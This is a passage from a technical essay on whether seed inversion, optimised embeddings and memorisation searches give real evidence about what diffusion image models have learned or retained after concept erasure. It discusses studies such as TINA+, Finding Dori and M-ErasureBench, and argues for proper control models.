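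Practical samplers take larger steps, which introduces errors, but some designs remove them. *There and Back Again* cites two, EDICT and BELM. EDICT keeps two copies of the latent and updates each using the network's output at the other. To undo an update, the program recomputes that output from the unchanged copy and subtracts it. This works whatever the network's weights are, so a perfect reconstruction from such a sampler shows that the updates can be reversed but is not evidence of what the network has learned.

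Autoregressive generators, which build a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, can reach any image for a different reason. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the usual formula never makes that probability exactly zero. Every sequence can therefore occur unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. For a picture of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384, a network that gave all tokens equal probability would assign each sequence a probability of about $10^{-4316}$. That network could produce the backpack photograph, but it could also produce every possible arrangement of static.

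### An untrained network as a control

Researchers have used inversion mainly to test concept erasure. In the TINA paper (March 2026), Xiang and colleagues asked whether erased models could still draw the removed concepts. An erased model steers away from a concept when the prompt names it, so inverting with that prompt fails, and the researchers used an empty prompt instead. Plain inversion drifts badly without a prompt. TINA corrects the drift by adjusting each latent 25 times until it nearly satisfies the exact DDIM rule.

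One study recovered supposedly erased concepts from models treated with each of the twelve erasure methods it tested. It called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived.

In August 2026 the same group published TINA+, which includes the control experiment the first paper lacked. Xiang and colleagues ran the inversion on an untrained network with Stable Diffusion's architecture and random weights, so any recognisable reconstruction was a false positive. They used 50 target pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of the singer Taylor Swift, and evaluated the results with automatic classifiers.

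| Inversion method on the untrained network | Van Gogh's style recognised | Taylor Swift recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The more accurate inversion method produced more false positives than plain DDIM. This undermines much of the earlier evidence on styles. In the March paper, TINA recovered Van Gogh's style in 70% of cases from a model treated with the erasure method ESD, and in 44% from one treated with STEREO, which was designed to resist attacks. The rate for an untrained network, which has learned nothing about painting, was 60%, higher than the rate for the STEREO model.

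The zero network may explain why this happens. Xiang and colleagues found that on the untrained network, the latent's energy (its squared norm) fell during inversion when it should have risen. The zero network's latents also lose energy, shrinking from $z_0$ to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$ during inversion.

TINA+ adds a penalty for this collapse. If someone mixes real noise into an image latent $z_0$ in the ordinary way, the expected energy at noise level $t$ is

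$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D,$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the latent. With the weights $u_t$ and $v_t$ as before, the variance around this value is $V_t = 2v_t^2\,\big(v_t^2 D + 2u_t^2\|z_0\|^2\big)$. Xiang and colleagues express the shortfall in standard deviations,

$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{V_t}},$$

and penalise the optimiser whenever $r_t$ drops below −10. They also skip the first tenth of the inversion steps, where the calculation is fragile, and put real noise there. This is the "noisy start" in the table. It did not suffice by itself, because the energy collapsed again later in the climb.

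For the zero network, $r_T$ is about −90, far beyond the limit of −10. That limit is generous, because at step $T$ it corresponds to a norm of about 121, and fewer than one random seed in $10^{23}$ has a norm that low. The penalty therefore excludes gross failures without requiring the seed to be typical, and Xiang and colleagues describe it as a weak criterion. It stayed inactive on the trained Stable Diffusion model, which suggests that it does not distort inversions that were already sound.

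### What the constrained test found in erased models

With the penalty in place, the erased models still reproduced most of the pictures. For churches, the classifier recognised the concept in an average of 89.5% of reconstructions across eight erasure methods, and no method brought the rate below 78%. For tench, a freshwater fish, the average was 75.0%. For Van Gogh's style, it was 66.8%, and STEREO had the lowest rate at 46%.

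The results for faces show the largest gap between inversion and attacks through the prompt. Xiang and colleagues tested models from which ESD or STEREO had erased one of three celebrities. On the STEREO models, five attacks that search for a prompt recovered none of the three, while TINA+ recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases. Xiang and colleagues also erased parachutes from PixArt, which has a different architecture. Ordinary prompting recovered parachutes in none of 50 cases, and TINA+ recovered them in 42.

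The test therefore detects some difference between an erased model and an untrained network. Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure often breaks the link between a word and the visual knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. But an untrained network lacks knowledge of pictures in general as well as knowledge of churches. Erasure leaves the general knowledge mostly intact, or the model would be useless, and knowledge of edges, surfaces and shading might be enough to reconstruct a church.

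The choice of targets also made success more likely. The target pictures came from the original, unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4, and every erased Stable Diffusion model in the study is an edited copy of it. An edit that mainly changes how the model responds to a particular prompt would barely affect its behaviour with an empty prompt, so the model would still turn a given seed into nearly the same picture as before. This may be the surviving knowledge Xiang and colleagues have in mind, but it could also make these pictures easier to recover than photographs of churches from elsewhere.

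### Does it help if the seed is typical?

Rusanovsky and colleagues required a likely seed as well as a good reconstruction. They hypothesized that if a model has really forgotten a concept, no high-likelihood seed should yield a high-quality picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts, though not every method on every concept. For each picture, they found a seed with the inversion method ReNoise, using the picture's caption as the prompt, then measured the reconstruction quality and the seed's negative log-likelihood.

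With the prompt "cat", they rescaled one random seed to different norms, and the all-zero seed gave a poor picture despite having the best likelihood of all. They therefore compared seeds with the likelihoods that random seeds usually have. Their measure, the relative distance, is

$$d(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(L(E),\,L(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(L(R),\,L(\mathcal N)\big)} .$$

Here $E$ is the set of pictures showing the erased concept, and $R$ is a reference set of pictures without it, taken from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. $L$ of a set is the distribution of its seeds' negative log-likelihoods, and $L(\mathcal N)$ is the distribution for random seeds. The earth mover's distance, EMD, measures how much one distribution must shift to match another. A value near 1 means that the erased concept's seeds are about as close to random noise as the seeds of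 ordinary photographs. A model that had forgotten the concept should have a high value.

The erased models scored much like the unedited model. For churches, the unedited model had a reconstruction score of 28.71 decibels and a relative distance of 2.06. The seven erased models scored between 28.71 and 28.76 decibels, with relative distances from 1.78 to 2.17. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models still contain the concepts.

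For tench, the average reconstruction score was 31.41 decibels for the unedited model and for each of the seven erased models. The scores probably match because of something the eight models share, most likely the encoder and decoder, which the erasure methods don't change. The reconstruction score may therefore not depend on what the generator has learned.

The relative distance has a similar weakness. On the unedited model, it was 2.17 for parachutes and 0.52 for tench, although Stable Diffusion can draw both. Since nothing had been erased, a difference that large must come from the pictures themselves or from how the inversion method handles them.

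Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several distant seeds that produce the same picture. They started from an unrelated photograph, adjusted its image latent over 3,000 steps until the decoder's output matched the target, and then inverted that latent. Ten starting photographs gave ten different seeds. The average cosine distance between seeds was about 0.62 for churches and 0.80 for parachutes, compared with close to 1 for independent random seeds. They argue that this makes erasure harder than it looks, because a developer would have to deal with all the seeds.

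The generator need not be the reason one image has many seeds, however. The search first changes the image latent, using the fact that many latents decode to nearly the same picture. A deterministic sampler then gives each latent its own seed. The zero network would also have many distant seeds for one church, since its seeds are scaled copies of the image latents. The church reconstructions from these seeds averaged about 23 decibels, below the 25 that Rusanovsky and colleagues count as high quality.

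Another experiment gives typicality some support. A picture of a church was cut into 8 × 8 patches, shuffled, and inverted into a model that had supposedly forgotten churches. The shuffled picture's seed had a negative log-likelihood of 23.89 thousand nats, compared with 23.05 thousand for the intact church's seed. The first is about 7 standard deviations above the average for random seeds, 23.248 thousand, and the second is about 2 below it. Their norms are roughly 133 and 126.

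So the typicality condition can reject a picture. Random sampling would almost never produce a seed 7 standard deviations from the mean, while a deviation of 2 is unremarkable. Rusanovsky and colleagues take the result as a sign that inversion is not too powerful for the purpose, which is a reasonable reading of this example. The reconstruction of the shuffled picture also reached only 15 decibels.

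But this is one example, and a church image with its patches shuffled does not resemble any photograph. It doesn't show whether the test rejects an ordinary photograph of something the model never learned, which is what the auditor needs to know.

The seed's likelihood also depends on the auditor's inversion settings. ReNoise reconstructed the intact church at 26.3 decibels with 5 refinement iterations per step. Raising that to 10 lowered the score to 16.9 decibels and sharply reduced the seed's negative log-likelihood. ReNoise includes a term that discourages correlated noise, so the inversion method itself may make a seed look more random.

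### The picture left in the noise

A seed can have a norm close to 128 without being typical. The simplest example is an image latent rescaled to a norm of 128, which passes a norm test but is still clearly a picture.

A second derivation shows that a trained generator could return such a seed. Suppose somebody trains a diffusion model on nothing but static, so that its image latents are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best possible noise guess is then $\epsilon_\theta = v_t z_t$, and the DDIM step becomes

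$$z_{t-1} = (u_{t-1}u_t + v_{t-1}v_t)\, z_t .$$

For small steps the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the latent barely changes between top and bottom. The seed for any photograph is therefore nearly the photograph's own latent. If that latent has a norm near 128, the seed satisfies the energy constraint in TINA+ and passes a simple norm test, and the model reproduces the photograph even though it was trained only on static.

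Seeds from real models contain a weaker version of the same defect, which *There and Back Again* measured in seven diffusion models by averaging the 20 strongest correlations between entries within small patches. Random noise scored about 0.04. Latents from DDIM inversion scored 0.155 for SDXL and 0.498 for DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels. Those from a model trained on centred faces scored 0.045, close to random noise.

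The inverted latent varies less than it should where the photograph is plain, as in sky or a studio backdrop. For SDXL, the standard deviation was 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. All seven models showed the same difference. *There and Back Again* traces this difference to the start of the inversion, when the latent still has almost no noise. In plain areas, most of the error from reusing earlier noise predictions builds up in the first tenth of the steps.

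These traces might explain why the relative distance was so high for parachutes on an unedited model, though nobody has tested this. Parachute pictures contain a lot of empty sky, so their seeds may have too little variation, regardless of how well the model represents parachutes.

The traces that an image leaves in its inverted latent affect what the model generates. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) reports that latents inverted from sketches deviate noticeably from the standard normal distribution. Starting from an inverted sketch produced a sketch-like picture even when the prompt asked for a "photo".

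They also complicate one of the arguments for TINA+. Xiang and colleagues fed seeds for four erased concepts into the erased models and recorded the activity in a middle layer. The seeds barely grouped by concept, but the activity formed clear clusters, which Xiang and colleagues consider consistent with surviving knowledge of the concepts. A faint trace of a fish or a church in the seed could also produce such clusters. Running the same analysis on a model that had not been trained on those subjects would show whether the clusters depend on the model having learned them.

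*There and Back Again* removes most of the correlation by replacing the first few inversion steps with random noise and inverting from there. In the DiT model, replacing 4% of the steps lowered the correlation from 0.16 to 0.04, the value for random noise, and raised the average reconstruction error only from 0.05 to 0.07. On SDXL, ReNoise lowered the correlation only from 0.16 with plain inversion to between 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.08 for random noise. The same correlations appear in flow-matching models such as FLUX.1.

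An auditor should therefore start the inversion with real noise and check the seed's local correlations as well as its norm. If the seed fails these checks, the reconstruction does not meet the reachability criterion. A seed that passes resembles a random draw in the respects tested, but the checks don't measure how often random draws lead to such a picture.

### One seed or a region of seeds

However typical it looks, the recovered seed is a single point. The probability that the model draws the logo is the total over all the seeds that lead to it:

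$$\Pr[\,G(z,c)\in C\,] = \int \mathbf 1\big[G(z,c)\in C\big]\;\mathcal N(z;0,I)\,dz ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the picture shows the logo and 0 otherwise. Inversion finds one point at which the indicator is 1. Whether the surrounding seeds also produce the logo depends on how smoothly the generator turns seeds into pictures.

The answer depends on where the latent lies in latent space. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) interpolated a grid of seeds between three random ones and generated 60,000 pictures from the grid with the same prompt. It rescaled every seed to a typical norm, so unusual norms cannot explain the results. The pictures changed little across large parts of the grid, but near certain boundaries a small change in the seed switched the picture from a mountain to a lion.

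Earlier experiments used only Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Irregularities of Latent Space Geometry in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, finds the same thing in Wan2.1 and in fast versions of FLUX and Z-Image that generate in a few steps.

Sharp boundaries result from producing varied pictures. Suppose half the seeds must lead to lions and half to mountains, with at most one picture in a million blending the two. If the seed is a single number from a standard normal distribution and the change happens at zero, where the density is about 0.4, the transition has to fit into an interval 2.5 millionths wide. A tiny change to a seed near that interval can therefore turn a lion into a mountain.

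An older paper, *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023), found that nearby noises give very similar pictures in diffusion models without prompts, which seems to contradict the newer finding. Both findings can be true if the seed space has wide stable regions with thin boundaries between them. An auditor can't tell from the reconstruction alone whether the recovered seed lies deep inside such a region or on a boundary.

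One test is to change the seed slightly, rescale it to its original norm, and generate again. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) makes a related measurement over longer distances. It follows a smooth path between two random seeds, runs the sampler at each point, and scores how irregular the resulting path of image latents is. It repeats this with the same two seeds under different prompts, because the prompt can change how the generator maps seeds to image latents.

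Stability is still almost no evidence of how often random seeds produce an image. Suppose the logo appeared for every seed within 60 degrees of the recovered one. That would be remarkably robust, since a seed at that limit is mostly fresh noise. But nearly all random seeds in 16,384 dimensions are close to 90 degrees from any given seed, so the chance of drawing one within 60 degrees is below one in $10^{1000}$.

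Common subjects get their probability from widely scattered seeds. If a model drew the logo whenever a fixed weighted sum of the seed's entries, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, exceeded 1.88, then 3% of random seeds would produce it. Most of those seeds would be almost at right angles to one another. Searching around a single seed would not reveal the 3% rate, but testing a few hundred independent random seeds would.

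### A trained model that never saw the concept

The most important control is a model that has learned about pictures in general but has never seen the concept. An untrained network is not a substitute, because it lacks general knowledge of pictures as well as knowledge of the concept.

Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment close to this control while studying something else. They took a diffusion model trained only on photographs of dogs' faces and inverted pictures of human faces, churches and galaxies into it. The model reconstructed these pictures well, but it produced dogs when they drew seeds at random in the usual way.

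The seeds for the unfamiliar pictures also looked normal by simple geometric tests. In this model's 196,608-dimensional seed space, two independent random seeds should be about 627 apart. Seeds recovered from dog pictures were 607 apart on average, those from churches 610, and those from human faces 611, so a test based on these distances would have rated the human faces as slightly more typical than the dogs.

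Zhu and colleagues also used a more sensitive test, a linear classifier trained on the inverted latents. It separated dogs from human faces with 97% accuracy and dogs from churches with 99%. So although the church latents have roughly the right size and spacing, they lie in a part of the space that the classifier can distinguish from that of the dog latents.

The reconstructions were also fragile. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise during generation, a human face gradually turned into something like a dog. To generate new human faces, they had to start from the seed of a real one, move a limited distance, and discard about 84% of the candidate seeds. An auditor could use the same noise test. If the logo disappears when a little noise is added during sampling, it probably depended on that particular seed.

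This experiment makes reconstruction weaker evidence that knowledge survived erasure. Under the hypothesis of Rusanovsky and colleagues, the dog model might well count as remembering churches. That would fit their definition of memory, which does not depend on the training data, but it would not help a developer find out whether erasure removed anything.

The evidence from dogs does not necessarily apply to the newer tests, because the dog model works on pixels and takes no prompt, and Zhu and colleagues did not apply the energy constraint from TINA+. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Rusanovsky and colleagues tested a text-to-image model trained without the concept, so the 89.5% for churches has no proper baseline. If a model that had never seen a church returned 10% of the pictures, the 89.5% would be strong evidence that knowledge of churches survives erasure, but if it returned 85%, the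 89.5% would mostly reflect general skill with pictures.

For the backpack, a suitable control may be easy to find. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can invert the same photograph into the public version, with the same prompt, inversion method and settings, and apply the same checks to both seeds. If both models reproduce the logo equally well, the reconstruction doesn't support the suspicion. An auditor could also calibrate the method with the 14 logos that Jang and colleagues found SDXL unable to generate, by inverting photographs of them into the unmodified SDXL. The share reconstructed intact would estimate how often reconstruction succeeds for a logo that the model cannot generate when prompted.

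## How much of the image did the auditor's own input supply?

In the auditor's test, the input could have supplied the whole picture. The auditor computed the recovered seed from the photograph, and the seed has 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the image latent it produces. An output is evidence about a model only to the extent that the input did not already specify that output. If a model reproduces a training photograph from its short caption, that is strong evidence that the model stored it. Reproducing the photograph from an optimised input is evidence only if the same amount of optimisation fails on pictures the model has not stored. Researchers have made that comparison for memorised images but hardly ever for erased concepts.

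### What each kind of input can hold

The model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, so each token can carry at most $\log_2 49{,}408 \approx 15.6$ bits. Ten tokens can carry at most about 156 bits, and an ordinary English phrase of that length carries much less.

The text encoder turns the prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. An array computed from ten tokens holds at most 156 bits, because there are no more possible arrays than ten-token prompts. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that these arrays are repetitive. The tokenizer fills the unused places after a short prompt with copies of the end-of-text marker, whose vector summarises the whole prompt. When Kim and No blanked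 out the vectors for the prompt's words, memorised prompts still gave pictures fairly similar to the originals, scoring 0.42 on a copy-detection measure where identical pictures score 1. When they kept only the word vectors, the score fell to 0.04.

The 156-bit limit no longer applies once an optimiser adjusts the text embedding's 59,136 numbers directly. At 16 bits per number, the embedding can hold about 946,000 bits, while the image latent it has to specify takes up only 262,000.

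A seed latent can also hold 262,000 bits, but how much information it gives the model about the photograph depends on how the auditor obtained it. A seed drawn at random before anybody looks at the photograph supplies none. Inversion works backward from the photograph to find a seed, so that seed may supply the whole image. An auditor who tries $N$ random seeds and keeps the best result supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 20 bits for a million seeds.

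### The bits needed to steer a generator to one picture

These capacities are upper limits, since an optimised embedding may have room for 946,000 bits and use only a few. Image compression is one way to measure how many bits a model needs. Vonderfecht and Liu used Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev as compressors, without retraining them, in *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (2025).

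The sender has the photograph. The receiver has the same model and the same stream of random numbers, so both can start from the same noise. At each step the receiver can compute the model's own distribution for the next latent, $p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)$. The sender, who knows the photograph's latent $z_0$, can also compute the distribution that leads towards it, $q(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,z_0)$. The sender then transmits just enough information for the receiver to draw from $q$ instead of $p_\theta$. Ideally, the total cost is

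$$L(x) \approx \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,z_0)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t)\big),$$

where the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured in bits, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. If the model would have gone towards the photograph anyway, the sender has almost nothing to transmit.

The number of bits the sender must send per step varies widely. Vonderfecht and Liu report as little as a quarter of a bit per step near pure noise and thousands of bits per step near the finished picture. The sender can stop early and let the model fill in the rest, which gives a similar picture instead of an exact one. When timing the method, Vonderfecht and Liu use the example of a one-kilobyte encoding, which is about 8,000 bits, or as much as fifty ten-token prompts could carry.

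Kimishima and Zhou (2026), in *Flux as a Codec*, worked out what determines this cost. Averaged over images, the cost of sending a latent with signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma$ has two parts:

$$I(X;Y_\gamma) + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\int_0^{\gamma}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat X_\theta - \hat X_{\mathrm{best}}\big\|^2\,d\gamma'.$$

Here $X$ is the image and $Y_\gamma$ its noisy version. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that even a perfect model would need. The integral adds a penalty for every noise level at which the model's estimate of the clean image, $\hat X_\theta$, differs from the best possible estimate, $\hat X_{\mathrm{best}}$.

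Plain pictures have short codes under any competent model, so the auditor should compare the suspect model with a control model:

$$\text{bits supplied by the suspect's training} = L_{\text{control}}(x) - L_{\text{suspect}}(x).$$

Since $L(x)$ approximates $-\log_2 p(x)$, this is the earlier comparison of two models' log-densities, expressed in bits. It still does not measure frequency.

Researchers have used the same idea to define memorisation in language models. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) bases its definition on the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text exactly. The text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length exceeds a threshold. That threshold can come from an ordinary compression program, or from a language model known not to have been trained on the text.

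Pictures have to be matched within some tolerance rather than exactly, and the tolerance strongly affects how much input the auditor must supply. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) raises a similar issue for text. A model may spread its probability over many near-verbatim versions that differ only in punctuation, so a test for one exact version would underestimate what the model has memorised.

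### Training images that come back from a caption

A caption can name a photograph without describing it in enough detail to reproduce it. Kim and No found that all previously reported memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion had fewer than 40 tokens, so each could carry at most about 610 bits. If such a prompt produces near-identical copies of a photograph with many different random seeds, most of the detail must come from the model.

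In the best-known demonstration, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of heavily duplicated training images and looked for copies among the outputs, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts. They also recovered 1,280 different training images from models trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. That attack needed a known, searchable training set and several models trained on different parts of it, and an auditor with one model and one photograph has neither.

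*Cyclic Denoising* also describes work by Somepalli and colleagues in which the text prompt was about as important a cause of copying as duplication, and models without prompts copied much less often.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain mathematically why the seed matters so little in these cases. Suppose the network has learned one caption and its training latent $z^\ast$ so well that, at the noisiest level, the expected squared error of its noise guess is at most $\varepsilon$. With $u_T$ and $v_T$ as the weights of image and noise at that level, the network's first estimate of the clean latent satisfies

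$$\Pr\big(\|\hat z_0 - z^\ast\| \le r\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{v_T^2}{u_T^2}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{r^2},$$

apart from a term that vanishes as the starting latent approaches pure noise. In Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, $v_T^2/u_T^2$ is about 212. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of a latent of norm 128, for at least 90% of seeds, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.08. A network that knew nothing about the picture would have an error of about 77, so the bound requires a thousandfold improvement. When the network has learned the pair that well, its first step already points to the training image from nearly every seed. Guidance then exaggerates the difference between that image and the average training image.

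The standard list of memorised prompts consists of 500 candidates that Ryan Webster released in 2023. Kim and No found that some reproduce an image only from certain seeds, and others match a different training image from the intended one. Only 86 were labelled as producing near-identical copies consistently across seeds. Kim and No added 372 prompts from another collection, keeping a prompt only if all ten seeds they tried gave a picture sufficiently similar to one training image.

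Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Exact copying largely disappears in version 2.1, and Kim and No attribute this to a new text encoder that no longer pads prompts with the end-of-text marker. They note that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. Developers have also trained newer models on data with fewer duplicates, so the rate of copying in version 1.4 is a poor guide to the rate in current generators.

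### A search with a fixed budget

An auditor who has no caption must search for an input, and the input they find may itself supply the picture. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how much searching it takes to reproduce a picture the model has not memorised.

One study used the 500 prompts on Webster's list to test whether two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, really remove memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pruning sets selected weights to zero. The study's main results cover the 112 prompts that return an almost pixel-perfect copy of a training image. The other 388 return only part of one, such as its background.

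For each memorised image, the researchers adjusted the text embedding for 50 steps so that the pruned model predicted the noise in that image more accurately. They drew new noise at every step, so the final embedding had to work from any seed. They generated ten pictures from different seeds and compared them with the training image using SSCD, a network that detects copies. An image counted as replicated if at least one of the ten scored above 0.7.

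With the original captions, the unpruned model replicated 98% of the images. Pruning with NeMo lowered this to 20%, and the search raised it to 99%. Pruning with Wanda lowered it to 0%, and the search raised it to 72%. The same 50 steps replicated almost none of the non-memorised images. A separate run with different search lengths gave these rates:

| Search steps | Memorised images, after NeMo | Memorised images, after Wanda | Non-memorised images |
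|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

Without a limit on the number of steps, the test could not distinguish memorised images from non-memorised ones. Replicating a non-memorised image reliably took about 500 steps, and after 1,000 steps all 100 photographs that Kowalczuk and colleagues had taken from the COCO collection passed the 0.7 threshold. The researchers had expected this because the search can adjust 59,136 input numbers to produce 16,384 output numbers.

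Controls turn a successful search into evidence. By Bayes' rule, success within $k$ steps multiplies the odds that the model has stored the picture by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{success within } k \text{ steps}\mid \text{stored})}{\Pr(\text{success within } k \text{ steps}\mid \text{not stored})}.$$

For the model pruned with NeMo, this factor is about 50 at 50 steps and 4 at 150. It falls to 1 by 1,000 steps because the search always succeeds. An auditor who began with odds of 1 to 100 that the model had stored a photograph would move to about 1 to 2 after success at 50 steps, but only to about 1 to 25 after success at 150.

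The factor of 50 is uncertain because it depends on a very small control rate. If Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the 2% on 100 images, the size of the sets they used to compare search lengths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, the factor would be only 14. They also seem to have run the controls on the unpruned model, since the two have the same image-quality score. Searching for non-memorised images in the pruned models would have been a closer match.

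Each search began from the image's own caption, which could also have supplied information about the image. Starting from random numbers instead made little difference. After 50 steps, the search replicated 99% of the images after NeMo and 78% after Wanda.

The search took about 200 steps to find pictures that the model had generated from ordinary prompts, fewer than it took to find outside photographs. Those pictures were neither training images nor memorised, so success after 300 steps might mean only that a photograph resembles what the model usually generates.

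The figure of 50 steps is specific to this search and model. When Kowalczuk and colleagues kept the embedding's norm within the largest value that real tokens can produce, non-memorised images took 2,000 steps instead of 500. Under a tighter limit, non-memorised images took 10,000 steps, while memorised images still took only 50. Limiting the norm therefore made false positives slower to find but did not rule them out.

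The search gave much weaker evidence about partial copies. For the 388 prompts that produce them, Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the foregrounds of the pictures separately. They found copies for 35% of the images after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% for the controls. These rates are only 5 and about 3 times the control rate.

The test can also come out negative. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to produce similar but different pictures whenever the search found a trigger. Afterwards the search replicated only 2% of the memorised images, the same as the control rate, and general image quality did not suffer. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% lowered the rate to 1%, but more than doubled the standard measure of image-quality error. The erasure method ESD, which targets concepts rather than single pictures, left the rate at 98%.

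Suitable controls for the backpack photograph would be similar product photographs taken after the model's release, because they cannot have been in its training data. If the search found the suspect photograph in 20 steps and the controls in 400, the auditor would have good evidence that the model had memorised the suspect photograph.

### Searching for an erased concept

It is harder to work out how much the input supplied for a concept than for a single picture. Picking one object out of a thousand takes only 10 bits, so almost any input can specify which concept to draw. To learn whether knowledge of a concept has survived erasure, an auditor must test whether the model can still supply the concept's appearance.

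Lu and colleagues distinguish between steering a model away from a concept and destroying its ability to draw it. They tried several kinds of input on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a concept erased. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. ESD-u is a version of ESD that retrains the denoising network.

| Input to the erased model | UCE | ESD-u | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
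|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Optimised text embedding | 71.2 | 31.8 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary prompt with extra noise | 21.9 | 27.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Image after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 32.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Image after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 36.9 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Picture with a part missing | 69.1 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 61.7 |

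The optimised embedding comes from textual inversion, which learns a new "word" from example pictures. People normally use it to make a model draw something it has no word for, such as their own dog. Some of the 71.2% for UCE could therefore reflect appearance that the embedding learned from the examples. The search failed on the model treated with gradient ascent, so it cannot make every model draw every concept, but that failure could also be due to the damage gradient ascent did to unrelated concepts.

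Lu and colleagues added noise after every denoising step so that generation could follow other paths. The noise contains no information about the concept, but they tried seven noise strengths and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. This selection matters even though it supplies only a few bits of information. If ordinary prompts produce the concept 4.4% of the time, at least one of seven independent images will show it about 27% of the time. Selection alone could therefore account for the 21.9% for UCE, but not for the 27.7% for ESD-u, where the same calculation gives only about 7%.

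The half-finished images came from the original, unedited model. Lu and colleagues ran that model for 5 or 10 of its 50 steps, then passed the result to the erased model to complete. Such an image still looks like static, but it can contain a surprising amount of information. If the $D$ entries of an image latent have a variance of 1, mixing it with fresh noise at signal-to-noise ratio $\gamma$ leaves at most

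$$\frac{D}{2}\log_2(1+\gamma)$$

bits about the image. In Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, this comes to roughly 170 bits after 5 steps and 450 after 10. The first figure is already more than a ten-token prompt can carry. The true amounts may be larger, because the noise in these images is not fresh but comes from a seed that the original model has already worked on.

Still, 170 bits cannot describe a church in any detail, so the erased model must have added most of what the classifier recognised. As with inversion, giving the same inputs to a model that had never seen churches would show whether a model can add this with only general knowledge of pictures.

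In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues gave each model a picture of the erased concept with one region removed, and the model filled in the gap. This test has a more basic problem because the classifier judged the whole completed picture, including the parts the model had been given. The classifier recognised the concept in more than 60% of cases for all seven erasure methods tested, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

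Lu and colleagues observe that STEREO and gradient ascent produce little or no meaningful inpainting, yet these methods score 63.8% and 61.7%. Most of each score must come from the visible part of the picture. Running the classifier again with the gap filled in plain grey would show how much. Lu and colleagues also scored the filled region separately for its match to the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. These scores distinguish the methods better because they leave out the context that the testers supplied.

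### Inputs that bring the concept with them

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared text, learned embeddings and inverted latents across three erasure methods. They erased ten everyday concepts, such as "airplane" and "cat", from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to look for them in the outputs. The figures are percentages of images in which the detector found the erased concept. Receler, the third method, includes training against adversarial prompts.

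| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent inverted on the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

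Like Xiang and colleagues, Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure mainly disrupts the link between text and image. Their results for inverted latents support this only weakly, because every latent came from a picture that already showed the concept, and they acknowledge that an inverted latent preserves information about the concept. A model that had never learned the concept might also return many of these pictures, a limitation shared by other inversion tests of erased models.

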